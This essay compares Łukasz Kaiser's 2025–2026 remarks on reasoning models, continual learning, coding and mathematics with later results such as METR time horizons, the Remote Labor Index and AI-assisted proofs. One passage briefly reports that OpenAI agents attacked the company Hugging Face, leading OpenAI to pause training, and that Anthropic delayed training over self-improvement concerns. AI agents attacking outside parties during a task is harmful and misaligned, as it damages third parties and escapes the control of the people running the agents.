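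Kaiser responded to Sutton in December 2025. *The Brain Behind OpenAI & Google* devotes about three minutes to this part of the interview, under a heading about whether reasoning models solve the problem, but does not record his answer. According to TeamDay's summary, he described reasoning as a new paradigm that needs about a tenth of the data. He therefore probably replied that Sutton's criticism applies to models that only imitate text, and that reasoning models also learn by trying things and getting a reward.

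Patel had put much the same argument to Sutton three months earlier, citing a model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that such a model could have the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned. This is a good answer, and Kaiser had conceded much of it when he said that reinforcement learning still depended on verifiable data.

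They disagree more about whether to start from human text. Sutton says that researchers who build on human knowledge always get stuck with it, and he points to AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess without human games and became stronger than its predecessor. But these games are among the most verifiable problems, with exact rules and a clear winner, so a program can play itself any number of times. For the conversation in the bar, there is no obvious alternative to starting from what people have said.

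Sutton also claims that nothing in gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's numbers, makes the network generalize well. A robot that has only ever picked up red cups on the left side of a table may have learned to pick up cups, red things, or whatever is on the left, since all three would have earned the same reward. This ambiguity is real, but Sutton's claim is too strong. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues found in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017) that networks large enough to memorize random labels for pictures still did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. So training must favour useful solutions at least some of the time, even if nobody fully understands why.

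Sutton now has a company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. That is more generous than "a dead end", Patel's summary of Sutton's position in 2025.

Sutskever's complaint is closer to Kaiser's. He told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" (quoted in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread*, 2025). He also thinks the idea of AGI overshot its target, since even a person does not know how to do everything and relies on continual learning. He would be content with something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn.

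Sutskever was puzzled that models did well on benchmarks but much worse in practice. He suspected that reinforcement learning or the choice of data was the cause, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview*. Kaiser's plan to train on arbitrary data might fix the problem if models practise on too narrow a range of tasks. But if reinforcement learning itself makes models narrow, more of it could worsen the problem.

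Tworek's criticism deserves particular attention because he helped build the models he is criticizing. According to Stellar Moments, he believes that a model becomes good at whatever its developers train it to do, but probably doesn't generalize very well beyond that. When it fails, it has no way to update what it knows. This is only partly true within a single task, since a model can notice a mistake in its chain of thought and try another approach, and the mathematics that models produced in late 2026 must have involved many failed attempts. But unless someone saves the lesson or trains the model on it, the model starts the next conversation without it.

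Tworek suspects that the large companies have neglected continual learning because they were busy with methods that already worked. Pachocki denies this. He agrees that continual learning "is the key" and says OpenAI is building it. Tworek also warns that current training is fragile, and that a model can start producing nonsense after a bad update, which people very rarely do. Sutton calls one form of this fragility, in which a network forgets old skills as it learns new ones, "totally curable".

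## What he expects in coding, mathematics and science, and how soon

Kaiser expects fast progress but does not appear to have given a date for AGI. Neither the transcript of his October 2025 talk nor the published notes and summaries of his interviews contain one. The closest he has come is saying that the next year or two might bring a very sharp improvement. He has been more specific about coding and mathematics, and a year later several of his statements can be compared with what happened.

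### Pace

On Matt Turck's MAD Podcast in November 2025, Kaiser described AI progress as a smooth exponential and said that pre-training still produced gains, disagreeing with some commentators who thought progress had stalled. In December, according to TeamDay, he told Jon Hernandez that he did not expect an AI winter, a long slump in funding and results like those of earlier decades. He thought there might be a very sharp improvement within a year or two, and found that a little frightening.

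These two views fit together less easily than they seem to. A smooth exponential doubles at a steady rate, and a sharp improvement suggests that the doubling itself will speed up. Kaiser's reasons point to a speed-up. He considered reasoning models a young method that developers had scaled up only a little, whereas scaling up pre-training alone was bringing diminishing returns. (Pre-training can still be worth the money at diminishing returns, especially since reinforcement learning works better from a stronger starting point.)

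*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. This counts against a single smooth curve of progress but supports Kaiser's explanation of where the new gains come from. Epoch AI cautioned that the acceleration may be weaker in work that is harder to check than programming and mathematics.

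METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This time horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026, when it was doubling about every 3.6 months, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. From 2019 to 2025 it had doubled a little less than twice a year, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Even at two doublings a year, it would have reached only about 10 hours by November 2026.

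The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were consistently wrong by as much as one person usually differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, which would put the 27-hour figure as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. METR has also moved to harder tasks, so the first and last figures do not come from quite the same test.

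### Chips and energy

TeamDay reports that Kaiser sees chips and energy as the ultimate limit on progress. He did not share some people's worry that OpenAI would be unable to use all the chips it was buying. This fits his view that learning from less data takes more computation. OpenAI also has to divide its chips between training the largest models it can and serving more than 800 million users.

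By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to some 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt. Sam Altman, its chief executive, hoped eventually to add a gigawatt every week at about $20 billion each. At that pace, the first 30 gigawatts would take seven months.

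Kaiser was right that researchers would find uses for the chips. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was spending over $600 a day on computing for AI agents, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. Researchers at the 90th percentile were spending over $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million over 250 working days.

But companies also held back training in 2026 for reasons other than a shortage of chips. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during the summer, according to Kahn. In November OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). Kaiser does not seem to have named safety as a limit on the pace. A few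 weeks' delay would hardly affect a two-year forecast, but longer pauses could matter more than the supply of chips.

### His statements and what followed

Besides METR's time horizons, the table uses the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. The index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether their work is at least as good as the professional's.

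| What Kaiser said | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| No winter, and perhaps a very sharp improvement in a year or two | December 2025 | Time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026 |
| Reasoning models can probably do most computer tasks already | December 2025 | The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026 |
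| ChatGPT should become quite good at Lean, he hoped within months | October 2025 | A specialised system used Lean to get a perfect score on the Putnam 2025, and an OpenAI disproof passed Lean in November 2026 |
| Models make small improvements to research, and large ones need learning from arbitrary data | October 2025 | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |
| Codex has made his own research ten times as productive | June 2026 | OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in September 2026 |

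The first forecast has held up well. It set no threshold, so almost any year of good progress would have fulfilled it, but it did contradict the people who expected a slowdown.

He may have been right about most computer tasks, even though the best agent could complete only one freelance project in 40 when he made the statement. A project combines many tasks, and one bad mistake can spoil it. If a typical project had ten tasks and the agent had to get all of them right, a success rate of 69% on each would produce a score of about 2.5%. By the same arithmetic, the 41.3% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 would require about 92% on each task. A client who needed a finished project in 2025 would still have got little benefit from the best agent.

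### Coding and the research intern

Kaiser said of coding in late 2025 that the tools had gone from adequate to a real help in about three months. According to TeamDay, he said that about half the time people now asked Codex to write the code first. Outside measurements soon showed a similar jump. In January 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the previous record holder, reached about 12 hours, though the margin of error ran from 5.3 to 66. In March Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours was close to her original forecast, although it came from the newer tasks.

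The figure of a tenfold gain in his own research comes from Jacob Effron's description of the June 2026 interview in the Unsupervised Learning notes, which do not explain how Kaiser arrived at it. People are poor judges of such gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools have improved enormously since then, so a real gain is very likely, but an impression is not enough evidence that it is tenfold.

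Kaiser's tenfold gain and a much smaller gain for a whole company can both be real, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half waiting for experiments and deciding what to try next. If an agent makes only the coding ten times as fast, the whole job goes about 1.8 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic in November 2026 was similar. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. By their calculation, AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast.

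OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays is easy to misread for a similar reason. The company measures it in "agent-workdays of effort", which include any time agents spend on experiments nobody needed. Kahn quotes that phrase but describes the figure as more than three days of research output for each day that people work.

Effron also asked Kaiser how close AI was to working as a research intern. They discussed this for nearly nine minutes, but the published notes do not include his answer. In July, Palazzolo (2026) reported from a machine learning conference in Seoul that another OpenAI researcher considered GPT-5.6 better at AI research than most human interns. In September, OpenAI announced that, by its own metrics, it had reached its goal of an automated intern.

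The company defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". The claim is plausible by that definition. But someone has to define the tasks well first, which is often the harder part of supervising an intern. The definition also does not require the system to learn on the job, which a good human intern does.

### Mathematics

The best-documented of Kaiser's examples is the theorem that a model improved in 17 minutes. He credited it to a colleague called Sebastian, very probably Sébastien Bubeck, who described such a case in August 2025. The theorem concerned gradient descent, which lowers the value of a function in repeated steps. The original paper was about how large the steps can be if no drop in value may be bigger than the one before. It proved that steps of up to 1/L always meet this condition and that steps above 1.75/L sometimes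 don't, where L measures how quickly the function's slope can change. GPT-5 Pro proved that steps of up to 1.5/L always meet it, which closed two thirds of the gap. The human mathematicians had already closed the whole gap in a revised version of their paper.

Kaiser was therefore fair to call such results "little things". He hoped for a more basic change from Lean. Most research in mathematics consists of proofs, not numerical answers, and an expert has to check a proof written in English. A program can check a proof written in Lean's formal language, so reinforcement learning can be applied to much more of mathematics.

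According to the notes to *The MAD Podcast with Matt Turck*, a system called AxiomProver used Lean to solve all 12 problems of the Putnam 2025, an exam for North American undergraduates. The exam took place two months after Kaiser's talk. However, he had been asked about ChatGPT, and AxiomProver is a specialised system from another company. In November 2026, 13 months after the talk, the researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that Lean had verified OpenAI's own disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that month. The conjecture concerned the number of edges one must follow between two corners of a many-sided shape. Kaiser was right about the direction, but nothing public shows when ChatGPT itself became good at Lean.

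The Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, is a harder case for Kaiser. Its proof with AI supports half of his scheme, because the most spectacular results came in mathematics, the field where a checker can do the most. But in October 2025 he had contrasted small improvements with "big things", and said that reaching the big things would mean going beyond mathematics and code to arbitrary data. In OpenAI's transcript, he could be talking only about other sciences. A few minutes later, though, he said that learning from arbitrary data would help models see beyond "the technical parts of a lemma", so he evidently had mathematics in mind as well.

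One defence is that the laboratories may since have learned to train on arbitrary data. They publish too little about their methods for outsiders to rule this out. A simpler explanation is that a solution to a famous open problem can still be checked. Nobody has to judge whether the Riemann hypothesis is worth proving, and a proof is right or wrong however much intuition it took to find. Yet no model could have practised on such a problem in the usual way, because a checker would have rejected every attempt until one worked. The skill must have come largely from easier problems, and it transferred to harder ones than Kaiser's remarks suggested it would.

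The result is weaker evidence about learning from little data, because mathematicians had been writing about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, and a model had far more to read than the three or four papers in Kaiser's example. A better test of what he thought was missing would be whether a model can propose a definition or conjecture that mathematicians then choose to work on.

### Science and judgment

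Kaiser said in October 2025 that scientists in many fields were starting to get small improvements from reasoning models. He did not say when large ones would come, but his scheme implies that AI should advance first where a computer can check the result, then where a quick laboratory test can, and last where the answer takes years. It might take a week to test whether a new material conducts electricity as predicted, and a decade to learn whether a drug prolongs life.

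Research also requires choices that no test can settle quickly, and METR's November 2026 update included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. These results are the best evidence so far for Kaiser's view that the lack of a checkable answer is an obstacle, since the same models did very well at coding.

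Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score. The Remote Labor Index is further evidence of this, because people judge the projects and a client's idea of good work is hard to reduce to a formula. But clients say in advance what they want, and the models seem to do worst when they have to choose what is worth making.

### Other people's dates

OpenAI has been much more willing than Kaiser to name dates. In the autumn of 2025 it set a target of September 2026 for the research intern and March 2028 for a fully autonomous AI researcher, which would run its own projects. It has since said that it met the first goal, and it has kept the date for the second. Kaiser worked at OpenAI when it announced both targets, but he has not endorsed either in his published remarks.

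The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects even more, and sooner. Its milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than replace its AI with the best human team in the world. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues all forecast that this would probably happen in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is harder to reach than OpenAI's, which only requires an AI researcher that works independently, yet the group's predicted date is at least two months earlier than OpenAI's.

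The group's dates have moved a lot. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. As recently as August he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The latest change depends heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace plausible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't examine the estimate properly.

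Kaiser's reluctance to give dates seems sensible, given that forecasts can move by a year in a few months. But his "year or two" ends in December 2027, as does the AI Futures Project's forecast, and only the project's forecast describes an event that could clearly fail to happen.
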